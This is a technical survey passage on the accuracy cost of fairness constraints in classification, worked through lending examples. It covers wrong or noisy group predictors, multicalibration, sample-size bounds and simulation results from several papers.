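Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove the general result for exact equality, with one feature and a cut-off for each group. If the records understate the disadvantaged group's scores by a constant factor, the resulting classifier still satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity on correct data, but it violates equal false positive rates. If the records instead mislabel unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, the classifier still satisfies demographic parity and equal false positive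 rates but generally violates equal opportunity.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the first case, biased labels, on FICO credit scores by lowering the repayment probabilities of black borrowers. The gap in false positive rates rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04, while demographic parity and equal opportunity still held. The lender lost money even under those two criteria, because the biased records raised the cut-offs for both groups. A criterion can therefore hold despite biased labels without preserving the accuracy of the decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh also show that errors in measuring applicants' features can lead to violations of all three criteria.

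### The two-point example

Xian and Zhao also construct populations in which a wrong group predictor lowers accuracy by an amount proportional to their bound. In lending terms, half of all applicants have a steady income and always repay, while the rest lack one and always default. A lender that approves exactly those with a steady income makes no errors. Groups A and B are the same size, and 55% of A and 45% of B have a steady income, so this perfect classifier has an approval gap of 0.10. A blind lender wrongly believes the figures are 60% and 40% and computes a gap of 0.20. Its group-predictor error, ε, is 0.10.

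To shrink the gap, the lender has to make approval depend less on income. If it halves the difference between the approval rates of people with and without a steady income, it halves the gap and gets a quarter of its decisions wrong. For any tolerance α below the gap, the error rate is ½(1 − α/gap). Using the true gap of 0.10 in this formula gives the error rate of the fair optimum, but the lender uses 0.20.

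| Tolerance α | Fair optimum's error | Built classifier's error | Excess risk (points) | Sharper bound (points) | Achieved gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 16.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 25% | 25 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 | 16.7 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

At α = 0.10, the excess risk equals the sharper bound and is a quarter of the original bound. At the other positive tolerances in the table, it is below both. Xian and Zhao come within a factor of four of their bound at every α by choosing, for each α, a population whose true gap equals α. In any single population of this kind, excess risk rises to a peak as α tightens, then falls back to zero at exact equality. The factor of 1/α therefore describes the worst population for each tolerance, and a particular lender's accuracy may not follow that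 pattern as the lender tightens α.

Near zero tolerance, this lender's accuracy falls more slowly than the fair optimum's. It starts falling at a tolerance of 0.20 instead of 0.10, but each hundredth of tightening then lowers it by 2.5 points instead of 5. Between α = 0.10 and exact equality, the lender's classifier loses 25 points, compared with 50 for the fair optimum. Xian and Zhao offer sensitivity to the group predictor as an explanation for a rapid fall in the high-fairness regime, but in their own example accuracy falls early and gradually.

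The lender loses accuracy, but because it overestimates the gap by a factor of two, it also makes the true gap half as large as it intended. At a nominal disparity of 0.10, its classifier has an error rate of 25% and an achieved disparity of 0.05. The fair optimum at 0.05 has the same error rate. When error is plotted against achieved disparity, the classifier lies exactly on the optimal curve. The lender could eliminate all of its excess risk by doubling its tolerance.

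Excess risk also rises and then falls in the previous section's neighbourhood example, where scores vary smoothly and a blind lender sets a cut-off for each of two neighbourhoods. Suppose group A makes up 80% of one neighbourhood and 20% of the other, but the lender believes the shares are 82.5% and 17.5%, so ε is 0.05. Excess risk is then about 0.05 points at α = 0.10, 0.04 points at α = 0.05 and 0.01 points at α = 0.01. It is zero at α = 0, because equal approval rates in the two neighbourhoods close the gap between groups whatever the neighbourhoods' composition. At α = 0.05, the sharper bound is about 10 points, over 200 times the actual excess risk.

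### Underestimating the gap

The opposite mistake, underestimating the gap, produces a steeper fall. Suppose the true gap in the two-point example is 0.20 and the lender believes it is 0.10. At a nominal tolerance of 0.10, the lender keeps the perfect classifier, which makes no errors and has an achieved disparity of 0.20. The fair optimum at α = 0.10 errs 25% of the time, so the lender's excess risk is −25 percentage points.

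As the lender tightens the tolerance from 0.10 to zero, its error rate rises from zero to 50%, or 5 percentage points for each hundredth, which is twice the fair optimum's slope. In this population, when the lender underestimates the gap, accuracy plotted against nominal disparity would stay high for longer than it should and then fall too fast near zero. Plotting accuracy against achieved disparity would again put the classifier on the optimal curve and remove the false acceleration.

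The λ correction for classifiers that exceed their tolerance exposes this too. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025), which deals with data in the form of curves, writes it as a split of excess risk into two parts:

**excess risk = distance from the optimal curve + λ × (fair optimum's disparity − achieved disparity)**

The distance is the corrected excess risk and is never negative. The formula also covers a classifier that is fairer than required, for which the second part is positive. When the gap is underestimated at α = 0.10, λ is 2.5 and the achieved disparity is 0.10 too high, so the second part is −25 points and the distance is zero. Underestimating or overestimating the gap only moves the two-point lender along the optimal curve.

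### Changing the wrong decisions

In the two-point example, a wrong group predictor does unusually little harm because the lender has so little choice. The only way to narrow the gap without needlessly losing accuracy is to weaken the link between income and approval, and a wrong predictor only changes how much the lender weakens it. With more varied applicants, a wrong predictor can also lead the lender to change the wrong people's decisions.

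Suppose that 1,000 applicants, half from each group, live in three districts:

| District | Applicants | Label score | Share from group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 250 | 0.6 | 80% |
| West | 250 | 0.6 | 50% |
| South | 500 | 0.1 | 35% |

The 1/2 cut-off approves everyone in East and West, which is 65% of group A and 35% of group B. The gap is 0.30 and the error rate is 25%. The best way to close the gap is to refuse everyone in East, which raises the error rate to 30%.

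Suppose a blind lender has mixed up the two districts and believes that West is 80% group A and East is 50%. At α = 0, it refuses everyone in West. Its error rate is also 30%, but West is actually evenly split between the groups, so the true gap is still 0.30. This is the largest gap the theorem permits, because ε is 0.30 here.

The lender's excess risk at the nominal tolerance is zero only because two terms in the decomposition cancel. With λ = 1/6, the violation of 0.30 contributes −5 points, so the classifier must be 5 points away from the optimal curve. The lender has lost those 5 points of accuracy without gaining any fairness, and changing the tolerance would not recover them as long as the lender keeps refusing people in the wrong district.

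### Calibrated group predictors

A lender can guard against this without knowing g exactly, but ordinary calibration of the group predictor is not enough. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people it gives a 0.8 probability of being in group A are in group A. Half of the applicants above are from each group, so a predictor that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 is calibrated. The gap computed with that predictor is zero for every classifier, so the lender would leave the true gap of 0.30 uncorrected.

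Multicalibration requires the predictions to be right on average within many subsets of the population. In Xian and Zhao's version, each subset contains the people who share the same label score and the same group predictions, and the predicted share of each group in the subset must equal its true share. They prove that the achieved disparity is then at most α. If the predictions miss this condition, the achieved disparity is at most α plus an error that counts only the average mistakes within the subsets. Mistakes about individuals cancel out if they average to zero within a subset, because the lender's rule uses only the label score and the group predictions and so treats everyone in the subset alike.

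In the three-district example, a predictor that does not distinguish East from West would give both districts their average of 65% group A. It satisfies the condition, since everyone in the two districts has the same score and the same prediction. The results for each predictor are:

| Predicted share from group A (East, West, South) | Error at α = 0.15 | True gap | Error at α = 0 | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
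| Exact: 80%, 50%, 35% | 27.5% | 0.15 | 30% | 0.00 |
| Mixed up: 50%, 80%, 35% | 27.5% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Uninformative: 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Averaged: 65%, 65%, 35% | 30% | 0.15 | 35% | 0.00 |

With the averaged predictor, the lender gets exactly the fairness it asked for but loses twice as much accuracy. It cannot tell that only refusals in East narrow the gap, so it refuses people in both districts at random and needs twice as many refusals. At exact equality, it refuses everyone. Multicalibration therefore guarantees fairness but does not limit the loss of accuracy.

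Excess risk also grows in this case as the tolerance tightens. It is zero at α = 0.30, 2.5 points at α = 0.15 and 5 points at α = 0, where it reaches the sharper bound. The growth is steady, so the predictor makes the whole curve steeper rather than adding a sudden drop near zero.

Xian and Zhao recommend calibrating the group predictor when the lender needs a high level of fairness, and their benchmark experiments partly support this. Calibration requires data on people's true groups, which a lender may not have alongside its loan records. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) considers a lender that can train a group predictor on one dataset but has no group records in the dataset with the labels. The paper gives the largest violation of equalized odds consistent with the available information and finds the classifiers that minimize this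 worst case. Correcting for the predicted groups as if they were the true ones achieves that minimum only under some conditions.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for scores instead of decisions. A score's calibration error on a true group is at most its calibration error on the predicted group plus a term that depends on how often the group prediction is wrong. If the prediction is wrong for 4% of people, that term is at most 0.04, and it is smaller if the score's mean squared error is below 0.04. A lender can compute this limit without seeing anyone's true group in its own data, but the limit does not directly bound the gap in approval rates.

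### Noisy group labels

Lenders that do record groups may record them wrongly, because applicants misreport them or someone guessed them from names and addresses. Random mistakes make the recorded groups look more alike than the true ones. If the groups are equally large and each label is wrong with probability f, independently of everything else, the gap between the recorded groups is 1 − 2f times the true gap. With f = 0.3, a true gap of 0.25 looks like 0.10. The lender underestimates the gap, as in the reversed two-point example, and gives up less accuracy than the tolerance requires.

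*FairSplit* (2026) shows this effect for a method that penalises unfairness during training, tested on a dataset of celebrity photographs. Average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, takes the place of accuracy:

| Training | Average precision | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 84.5 | 52.8 |
| Penalty, correct group labels | 80.4 | 18.3 |
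| Penalty, 10% of group labels flipped | 82.8 | 28.3 |
| Penalty, 30% of group labels flipped | 85.5 | 53.1 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, both the fairness gain and the loss of precision had disappeared.

One remedy is to tighten the tolerance on the recorded groups. To keep the true gap within 0.10 when f = 0.3, the lender would set α to 0.04. In *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021) compare their own method with an earlier one of this kind, LZMV. They flipped the recorded sex of 30% of women and 10% of men in the Adult income data. As the target difference between the sexes fell from 0.10 to 0.04 and then to 0.01, LZMV's accuracy fell from 78% to 67% and then to 35%.

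That is a clear example of accuracy falling faster near zero, but the constraint cannot explain it. About 76% of people in the data have low incomes, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is about 76% accurate and treats the sexes identically. The fair optimum must be at least that accurate at every tolerance, so at a target of 0.01, at least 41 points of the loss are excess risk. A wrong group predictor cannot explain those points either if the method solved its problem exactly, because the solution would have been at least as accurate as the constant classifier.

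Celis and colleagues instead give up some fairness to protect accuracy. They assume that the lender knows how often each group's labels are wrong, and use these error rates to estimate the true groups' approval rates from those of the recorded groups. They then loosen the fairness requirement slightly so that the fair optimum is likely to satisfy it. With high probability, the chosen classifier therefore makes no more errors on the training data than the fair optimum. However, its fairness, measured as the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest, may fall short of the target by up to three times the amount of loosening. On Adult, the method avoided LZMV's collapse. With a target ratio of 0.9, it averaged a ratio of 0.85 and an accuracy of 76%, which a constant prediction would have matched.

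Xian and Zhao's proof shows why loosening the tolerance works. A wrong group predictor lowers accuracy because the fair optimum can have a computed gap of up to α + ε, which fails the lender's check. If the lender allows a computed gap of α + ε, the fair optimum always passes and the excess risk cannot be positive, but the limit on the true gap rises from α + ε to α + 2ε. With α and ε both at 0.05, the lender can keep the original tolerance and risk losing up to half of the fair optimum's advantage, with a true gap of up to 0.10, or loosen the tolerance and keep all of the advantage, with a true gap of up to 0.15.

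Group labels may also be wrong in ways that are not random. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) let an adversary see the whole training set and change the group labels of a chosen share of people. Their method also loosens the constraint, and it rules out classifiers that approve so few people in some group that a few false labels could distort that group's approval rate. Given enough data, its error rate exceeds the fair optimum's by at most about twice the corrupted share. Its shortfall in fairness is proportional to the corrupted share divided by the share of the population that is both in a given group and approved by the fair optimum, taken for the group where that share is smallest.

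These guarantees weaken quickly as the adversary corrupts more labels. With a floor of 10% and a target of exact equality, corrupting 0.1% of the labels allows about 0.2 percentage points of added error and an approval-rate ratio of about 0.92 instead of 1. At 1% corruption, there is no longer any meaningful guarantee on fairness.

Celis and colleagues also prove that other methods cannot do much better. No method can guarantee an error rate closer to the fair optimum's than the share of labels corrupted. Guaranteeing near-exact equality can raise the worst-case error rate much further. With 0.1% of the labels corrupted and a floor of 10%, a method that guarantees a ratio within about 0.0005 of 1 could have an error rate almost 25 points above the fair optimum's. This is a worst case over all populations and all adversaries, and random mistakes in a lender's records would normally do far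 less harm.

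## Proofs under limited data: sample size, small groups and hidden group membership

A lender with a finite set of past applications can only estimate the gap between groups, and the gap in its sample differs from the true one by chance. To be confident that the true gap is within the tolerance, it has to aim for a sample gap smaller than the tolerance, which lowers accuracy. Hou and Zhang prove that this loss of accuracy depends on the fairness multiplier λ, the rate at which the lowest error achievable within the tolerance rises as the tolerance tightens.

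### Measuring the gap on a sample

Suppose a lender that wants equal opportunity has records of 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these, 5,400 in A and 400 in B repaid. If a rule approves about 70% of the repayers in each group, the measured gap between the two approval rates has a standard error of about 0.024. To be 95% sure that the true gap is at most α, the lender needs a measured gap about 0.04 below α.

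Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 400 repayers in group B. Doubling the number of records from group A would leave the margin at almost 0.04, while doubling the number from group B would reduce it to 0.03. A large dataset can therefore be too small for a tight tolerance if it has few records from one group.

Hou and Zhang build the safety margin into their method. The lender estimates the label score η and the effect φ of each approval on the gap from one set of records. It then uses a second set, the calibration sample, to find the smallest λ that brings the measured gap down to α minus the margin. For any population, if α is not too small, the true gap is then at most α with a probability the lender chooses, such as 95%. Earlier methods, including Xian and Zhao's, allow the true gap to exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

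The margin in the proof is far too large for practical use. Getting it down to 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 57 million people with positive labels in each group, under the formula for equal opportunity. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest valid margin. Their experiments use a simpler formula that needs only about 1,200 people with positive labels.

### Three sources of excess risk

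Hou and Zhang's main theorem says that, up to a constant factor, the excess risk of their classifier is at most

**λ × ε_gap + (ε_η)^(1+γ) + (λ × ε_φ)^(1+γ)**

where λ is the size of the multiplier, ε_gap is the sampling error of the disparity, and ε_η and ε_φ are the largest errors in the estimates of η and φ. The exponent γ describes how few people lie near the cut-off. The share of people within a small distance u of it is at most proportional to u^γ, so a large γ means that borderline cases are rare. Evenly spread scores have γ = 1.

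The first term is the price of the safety margin. A lender that aims below α leaves some of its tolerance unused, and each unit of unused tolerance adds about λ to the error rate. The uniform example from the section on perfect knowledge, where an aware lender must satisfy demographic parity, shows the size of this loss. With 1,000 calibration records per group, the lender needs a margin of about 0.04:

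| Tolerance α | Multiplier λ | Error added by the margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The same sampling error lowers accuracy three times as much at α = 0.05 as at α = 0.20. The loss is still small, because λ is small for this lender.

The second term comes from errors in the label score. An error of size u can only change decisions for people within about u of the cut-off, whose share is at most proportional to u^γ. Because these people are close to borderline, each wrong decision adds at most about 2u expected errors. Multiplying the two bounds gives a term proportional to u^(1+γ). In the uniform example, when the constraint doesn't bind, halving an overestimate of group A's scores cuts the loss to a quarter.

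The same reasoning explains the third term. The lender approves when 2η − 1 > λφ, so an error in φ moves the boundary by λ times that error.

Only the first term lacks the exponent 1 + γ. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the calibration sample, even if almost nobody is near the cut-off. Hou and Zhang point out that when λ is 1 or more, a classifier under a fairness constraint cannot converge faster than 1/√n, although an unconstrained classifier can in easy problems.

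The two explanations for a rapid fall in accuracy are connected because λ is also the slope of the fair optimum's curve. Where the best achievable accuracy falls steeply, the bound also allows the largest loss from estimation errors. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover the case where the unconstrained classifier's gap is very close to α.

### How large the multiplier can get

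For an aware lender under equal opportunity, λ is at most the share of the population that belongs to the favoured group and would repay. As under demographic parity, this is because the favoured group would no longer be ahead at any higher value. A tight tolerance therefore cannot magnify errors without limit. In the lending example from the first section, the limit on λ is 600 of 2,000 applicants, or 0.3, and the actual λ is 0.1.

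For a blind lender, Hou and Zhang prove only that λ is at most 1/α. The fair optimum approves an applicant only if 2η − 1 is at least λφ. If we average both sides over the population, counting refused applicants as zero, the left side is the share of people approved correctly minus the share approved wrongly, which is at most 1. The right side is λ times the gap, or λα, so λα ≤ 1.

The errors that λ multiplies also depend on the setting:

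| Setting | Limit on λ | Errors multiplied by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Aware, demographic parity | Smaller group's population share | Sampling error, group shares |
| Aware, equal opportunity | Population share of the favoured group's repayers | Sampling error, label score |
| Blind, demographic parity | 1/α | Sampling error, group predictor |
| Blind, equal opportunity | 1/α | Sampling error, group predictor, label score |

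A blind lender can therefore lose more accuracy, both because it has to predict the group and because its λ may be much larger. Hou and Zhang show that for every α there are populations in which λ is of order 1/α. In these populations, the features contain little information about the group, so each changed decision has little effect on the gap.

The neighbourhood example, in which a blind lender sets one cut-off for each of two neighbourhoods, shows how this happens. For every tolerance, choose the neighbourhoods' composition so that the unconstrained gap is 2α:

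| Tolerance α | Share from group A (first, second) | Unconstrained gap | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90%, 10% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 70%, 30% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 54%, 46% | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 0.002 | 6.25 |

The constraint lowers accuracy by 0.31 percentage points in every row. The slope gets steeper because the same loss occurs over a smaller and smaller range of α.

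### One population at a time

Each row of that table describes a different population. When a lender tightens its tolerance, the population stays the same and λ behaves differently. This follows from the convexity of the fair optimum's curve, though Hou and Zhang do not discuss it.

Let E(α) be the fair optimum's error rate. A convex curve lies above its tangents. The tangent at α has slope −λ, so it reaches E(α) + αλ at zero tolerance. Therefore

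**αλ ≤ E(0) − E(α)**

The right side also approaches zero as α does, because the curve has no jump at zero. (If it did, classifiers with ever smaller gaps would have a limit with no gap and a lower error rate than E(0), which is impossible.) So in any fixed population, λ grows more slowly than 1/α.

With two groups and a single gap, the same approach gives a stronger result. Let M be the largest gap that any rule based on the lender's features could produce. Reversing all of that rule's decisions gives a gap of M in group B's favour. The curve can therefore continue past exact equality, to rules that put B ahead, and the coin argument shows that the longer curve is still convex. Its slope at α is at most the average slope from there to the far end:

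**λ ≤ (error at the far end − E(α)) / (α + M)**

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so λ cannot exceed 1/M, however small α is. In the two-point example from the previous section, where people with a steady income always repay and M is 0.10, the limit at α = 0.10 is (1 − 0)/0.20 = 5, which equals the slope. With neighbourhoods that are 54% and 46% group A, λ is 0.63 at α = 0.01, 0.94 at α = 0.005 and 1.25 at exact equality.

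This also explains where 1/α comes from. The constraint can have an effect only if α is below M, so λ can be close to its limit of order 1/α only if M is not much larger than α. For two groups of equal size under demographic parity, a lender can estimate M from how well its features predict group membership. If the best possible prediction is right 54% of the time, M is 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08. For an aware lender, M is 1 because it can approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

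Xian and Zhao's bound for errors in the group predictor fits the same pattern, since it is roughly proportional to ε/α when errors are small. If λ is about 1/α and γ is zero, Hou and Zhang's third term is also proportional to the error divided by α. With a larger γ, small errors matter less. Both results describe the worst population for each tolerance. In a fixed population, λ levels off as the tolerance tightens, so Hou and Zhang's bound also levels off if the estimation errors stay the same.

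### What no method can avoid

An upper bound might reflect a poor method or a loose proof. Hou and Zhang rule this out for blind lenders by proving a lower bound. For any method that guarantees a gap of at most α with high probability, there is a population in which the excess risk is at least of the same order as their upper bound, up to logarithmic factors. This holds when α is at least about 1/√N, where N is the total number of records. Xian and Zhao had shown that their own method could not avoid a factor of 1/α, and Hou and Zhang extend this to every method with such a guarantee.

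For the sampling term, the proof uses two populations that are too similar to tell apart reliably from N records. Every classifier's gap is smaller in one population by the same proportion. A method that guarantees fairness in both must therefore leave some of the tolerance unused in the population with the smaller gaps.

Suppose a blind lender with α = 0.01 has 400 records from the two neighbourhoods. Group A makes up either 54% of the first and 46% of the second, or 58% and 42%. A lender that chose the closer match would be wrong about one time in five, so it can't be 95% sure which is true. To be safe, it has to assume 58% and keep the neighbourhoods' approval rates within 0.0625 of each other. If the true figure is 54%, the rates could have differed by as much as 0.125. In that case, the lender's cautious choice leaves a gap of only 0.005 and makes its error rate 0.39 points higher than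 necessary.

For blind lenders, excess risk rises as α falls, even though a tighter tolerance leaves fewer classifiers to search. Hou and Zhang give two reasons, both of which follow from λ growing as α falls. First, a larger λ increases the excess risk added by each unit of unused tolerance. Second, it makes the boundary between approval and refusal more irregular, because the rule depends on 2η − 1 − λφ and a large λ amplifies small variations in φ. An irregular boundary takes more data to estimate.

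The evidence for aware lenders is weaker. Hou and Zhang's lower bound for this case is the same as for classification without a fairness constraint, and it contains no λ/√N term. They suspect that the term is unavoidable here too but have not proved it.

### The smallest tolerance a sample can support

The fairness guarantee requires α to be at least twice the sampling error of the gap, plus an allowance for people whose effect on the gap the lender estimates with the wrong sign. An aware lender doesn't need this allowance because it knows everyone's group.

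Hou and Zhang prove for the blind case that, below this floor, a method with a fairness guarantee can have an excess risk that does not approach zero in some populations. Exact equality is the clearest example. No finite sample can confirm it for a rule that depends on people's features, so a lender that must guarantee it can only treat everyone alike.

For a blind lender, the floor also depends on how quickly the group predictor improves with more data. With four features and a reasonably smooth relationship between features and group, the predictor's error falls like N^(−1/4), so the lender needs 16 times as much data to halve it. Ignoring constants, the smallest workable tolerance is around 0.10 with 10,000 records and 0.03 with a million.

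The three-district example from the previous section shows what can go wrong below the floor. The lender had confused East, which is 80% group A, with West, which is evenly split. The allowance for this mistake is 0.30, so the theorem gives no guarantee for α = 0. Suppose the lender still raises λ until the gap disappears in a large calibration sample with correct group labels. It first refuses everyone in West, which leaves the gap at 0.30, and then also approves everyone in South, where nine in ten applicants default. This closes the gap, with 75% of each group approved, but the error rate is 70%, twice what it would be if the lender refused everyone.

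This floor applies to lenders that need a guarantee. A lender that only wants its gap to be close to α can set a much smaller nominal tolerance and avoid the safety margin, but the achieved disparity will often exceed α.

### Xian and Zhao's sample-size bound

Xian and Zhao have a separate theorem about sample size, which assumes that the label score and group predictor are exact and that the lender only has to estimate the weights in its decision rule. The bound on excess risk has two parts. One depends on the number of classes and groups but not on α. The other is proportional to

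**1/(α × smallest group's share × √N)**

The proof leaves the constant unspecified. If it is 1, and the largest possible error from a single decision is also 1, then keeping this part below one percentage point with 95% confidence requires the following sample sizes for two groups:

| Tolerance α | Smaller group's share | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 15 million |
| 0.10 | 10% | 370 million |
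| 0.01 | 50% | 1.5 billion |
| 0.01 | 10% | 37 billion |

Few lenders could collect this much data, and most would not need to. In the uniform example at α = 0.05, 2,000 calibration records were enough to keep the added error to 0.35 points, but the theorem requires about 480 million for the same accuracy. Most of the difference arises because the theorem contains 1/α, which is 20 here, where Hou and Zhang's bound has λ, which is 0.08. The first term is 250 times the second, and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio. The theorem is useful for showing that small groups and small tolerances both increase the need for data, but it is a poor guide to how much data a lender needs.

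Xian and Zhao also bound the achieved disparity. It can exceed the tolerance α by an amount that depends on the sample and the smallest group but not on α, so when α is small, the excess may be larger than α.

Xian and Zhao suggest overfitting as one reason accuracy falls quickly in the high-fairness regime. Meeting a very small tolerance on the sample requires very precise weights, which then fit the sample's quirks. This risk is limited with two groups and two possible decisions, because under demographic parity or equal opportunity the lender chooses only one number, λ. The risk is more serious with many classes. One of Xian and Zhao's tasks is to predict which of 28 occupations a biography describes, with equalized odds between men and women. Their method must then satisfy 3,136 constraints, and some combinations of occupation and sex may have few examples.

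### Excess risk that accounts for unfairness

Ordinary excess risk can be negative for a classifier that exceeds its fairness tolerance, so Zeng and colleagues correct it with a penalty based on λ and call the result fairness-aware excess risk. For aware lenders under demographic parity, they define it by measuring each mistake from the fair cut-off instead of 1/2.

In the uniform example at α = 0.10, the fair cut-off for group A is 0.56. Approving an applicant from A with a score of 0.55 lowers the expected number of errors by 0.10, so it reduces ordinary excess risk. The fairness-aware measure counts the same approval as a mistake of size 2 × (0.56 − 0.55) = 0.02. This measure assigns zero or more to each departure from the fair optimum, so its total is never negative. When the constraint binds, the total equals ordinary excess risk plus λ × (achieved disparity − α).

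For a lender that aims for a gap of 0.06 when α is 0.10, the fairness-aware excess risk is therefore lower than the ordinary excess risk. The ordinary excess risk is 0.27 points, but the fairness-aware measure subtracts the 0.24 points the lender lost by aiming below α, which leaves 0.03 points.

Hou and Zhang object that the fairness-aware measure may understate how hard fair classification is. They are right about a lender that must guarantee fairness, because the measure leaves out most of the accuracy lost to the safety margin. But the measure is more informative for comparing classifiers that miss the tolerance by different amounts.

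Zeng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on their measure. When the constraint binds, this bound has one part for errors in the label score and another for errors in the cut-offs. The second part matters most when very few people are near the fair cut-offs. Moving a cut-off then hardly changes the gap, so the sample gives little information about where it should be. With a sampling error of about 1/√n in the gap, the cut-off can be wrong by about n^(−1/(2γ)), and the resulting loss is of order n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

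This is slower than the rate for the label score only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β), where d is the number of features and β measures how smoothly the score varies with them. With six features and β = 1, γ has to exceed 4. At γ = 5, the error from the cut-offs shrinks like n^(−0.6) and the error from the scores like n^(−0.75). When scores are evenly spread, γ is 1 and errors in the scores dominate. If many people share exactly the cut-off score, like the 160 applicants at 0.75 in the first lending example, even a modest sample is enough to find the cut-off, and the second part disappears. None of these rates contains a factor of 1/α, which is consistent with the limit on λ for aware lenders.

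*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* gives similar results when each person's data is a curve, such as a recording over time. The classifier takes group membership as an input, and with high probability its disparity exceeds the tolerance α by at most a term of order 1/√n. Its error rate differs from the fair optimum's by at most the fairness-aware excess risk plus a term of order λ/√n.

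Which of these is larger depends on how hard the curves are to classify. The paper breaks each curve into components, numbered from most to least variable. Suppose the variance of component j falls like 1/j². If the average difference between positive and negative cases also falls like 1/j², the bound on fairness-aware excess risk shrinks only like N^(−1/6), so errors in the score outweigh the λ/√N term that fairness adds. If the difference falls like 1/j⁴, that bound shrinks like N^(−5/6), and the λ/√N term dominates in large samples. Curves can also contain enough information to classify everyone perfectly, and then equal opportunity holds automatically and λ is zero.

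## Simulations and estimates that separate the unavoidable loss from the avoidable one

Researchers cannot calculate the fair optimum exactly on real data. In a simulation they can, because they write the rules that generate people's features, groups and labels. They can then train a classifier on a sample and divide any rise in its error into the part the constraint makes unavoidable and the excess risk. This division holds only for the simulated population.

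### Hou and Zhang's main simulation

Hou and Zhang tested a classifier under equal opportunity on simulated people with five features. Within each combination of group and label, the features follow a normal distribution around a centre that was drawn at random once and then kept fixed. Positive cases from the larger group make up 49% of the population, and positive cases from the smaller group make up 12%. (The paper's shares for the four combinations add up to 109%, probably because 30% is a misprint for 21%.) In each of 100 repetitions, Hou and Zhang estimated the scores from 1,000 cases, set the fairness multiplier λ on another 1,000 and tested the classifier on 5,000.

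For blind classifiers, the error rates were:

| Tolerance α | Fair optimum | Hou and Zhang's classifier | Excess risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 21.7% | 25.3% | 3.6 |
| 0.17 | 22.3% | 26.7% | 4.4 |
| 0.14 | 23.5% | 28.6% | 5.1 |
| 0.11 | 24.9% | 29.4% | 4.5 |
| 0.08 | 26.3% | 31.2% | 4.9 |

Between α = 0.20 and α = 0.08, the classifier's error rises by 5.9 points and the optimum's by 4.6, so nearly four fifths of the extra loss is unavoidable for a blind classifier with these features. The optimum's error also rises faster as the tolerance tightens, by 0.6 points in the first step, 1.2 in the second and 1.4 in each of the last two. Excess risk grows at first and then stays between 4.5 and 5.1 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the later changes in excess risk may be little more than chance.

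For aware classifiers, the optimum's error rises from 15.5% to 16.1% over the same range, and the trained classifier's rises from 17.0% to 18.3%. Here the unavoidable part is slightly less than half of the trained classifier's increase, which is only 1.3 points.

In Hou and Zhang's tables, blind excess risk grows by 1.3 points as the tolerance shrinks, and aware excess risk grows by 0.7. The blind figure starts higher, so its proportional growth is smaller (36% compared with 47%). These results support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that blind excess risk "grows sharply" while aware excess risk stays "relatively stable". The blind classifier's total error does climb steeply, but most of the increase comes from the error that remains even with perfect knowledge. The optimal blind classifier's error is 6.2 points higher than the optimal aware classifier's at α = 0.20 and 10.2 points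 higher at α = 0.08.

### What the safety margin adds

Part of the excess risk in these figures comes from Hou and Zhang's safety margin. About 610 of the calibration cases have positive labels, so their formula gives a margin of about 0.07. The target gap is therefore 0.13 when α is 0.20, and only 0.01 when α is 0.08.

The achieved disparities averaged 0.131 and 0.043. The second figure is well above its target because it averages the size of the gap regardless of which group is ahead, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The calibration set has only about 120 positive cases from the smaller group, which gives the measured gap a standard error of about 0.05.

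The optimum's own curve gives a rough estimate of how much error the margin adds. Moving from a gap of 0.20 to 0.13 would raise even the optimum's error by about 2.3 points. At α = 0.08 the curve is steeper, with a slope of about 0.47, and because it is convex, it stays at least that steep at smaller values of α. Lowering the target by 0.07 from there therefore adds at least 3.3 points.

By this estimate, the margin accounts for about two thirds of the excess risk and at least 1.0 of the 1.3 points by which that risk grows. The rest of the excess risk is about 1.3 points at α = 0.20 and at most 1.6 at α = 0.08. As the optimum's curve steepens, it therefore raises the total loss both directly and by increasing the loss that the same margin adds, as Hou and Zhang's bound predicts.

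### Two methods without a margin

Hou and Zhang gave the same estimated scores to two other methods: a plug-in rule from Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's paper on linear disparity constraints, and the bias scores of Chen and colleagues. Neither has a safety margin. The results for blind classifiers were:

| Method | Excess risk at α = 0.20 (points) | Excess risk at α = 0.08 (points) | Average disparity at α = 0.08 | 95th percentile of disparity at α = 0.08 |
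|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang | 3.6 | 4.9 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| Plug-in rule | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.097 | 0.202 |
| Bias scores | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.157 |

The two rivals look far more accurate, but they often exceed the tolerance. In one run in twenty, the plug-in rule's disparity was more than two and a half times the allowed level. Hou and Zhang attribute the rule's larger variation to its use of φ, the estimated effects of each decision, to measure disparity. Errors in φ add to the ordinary sampling error.

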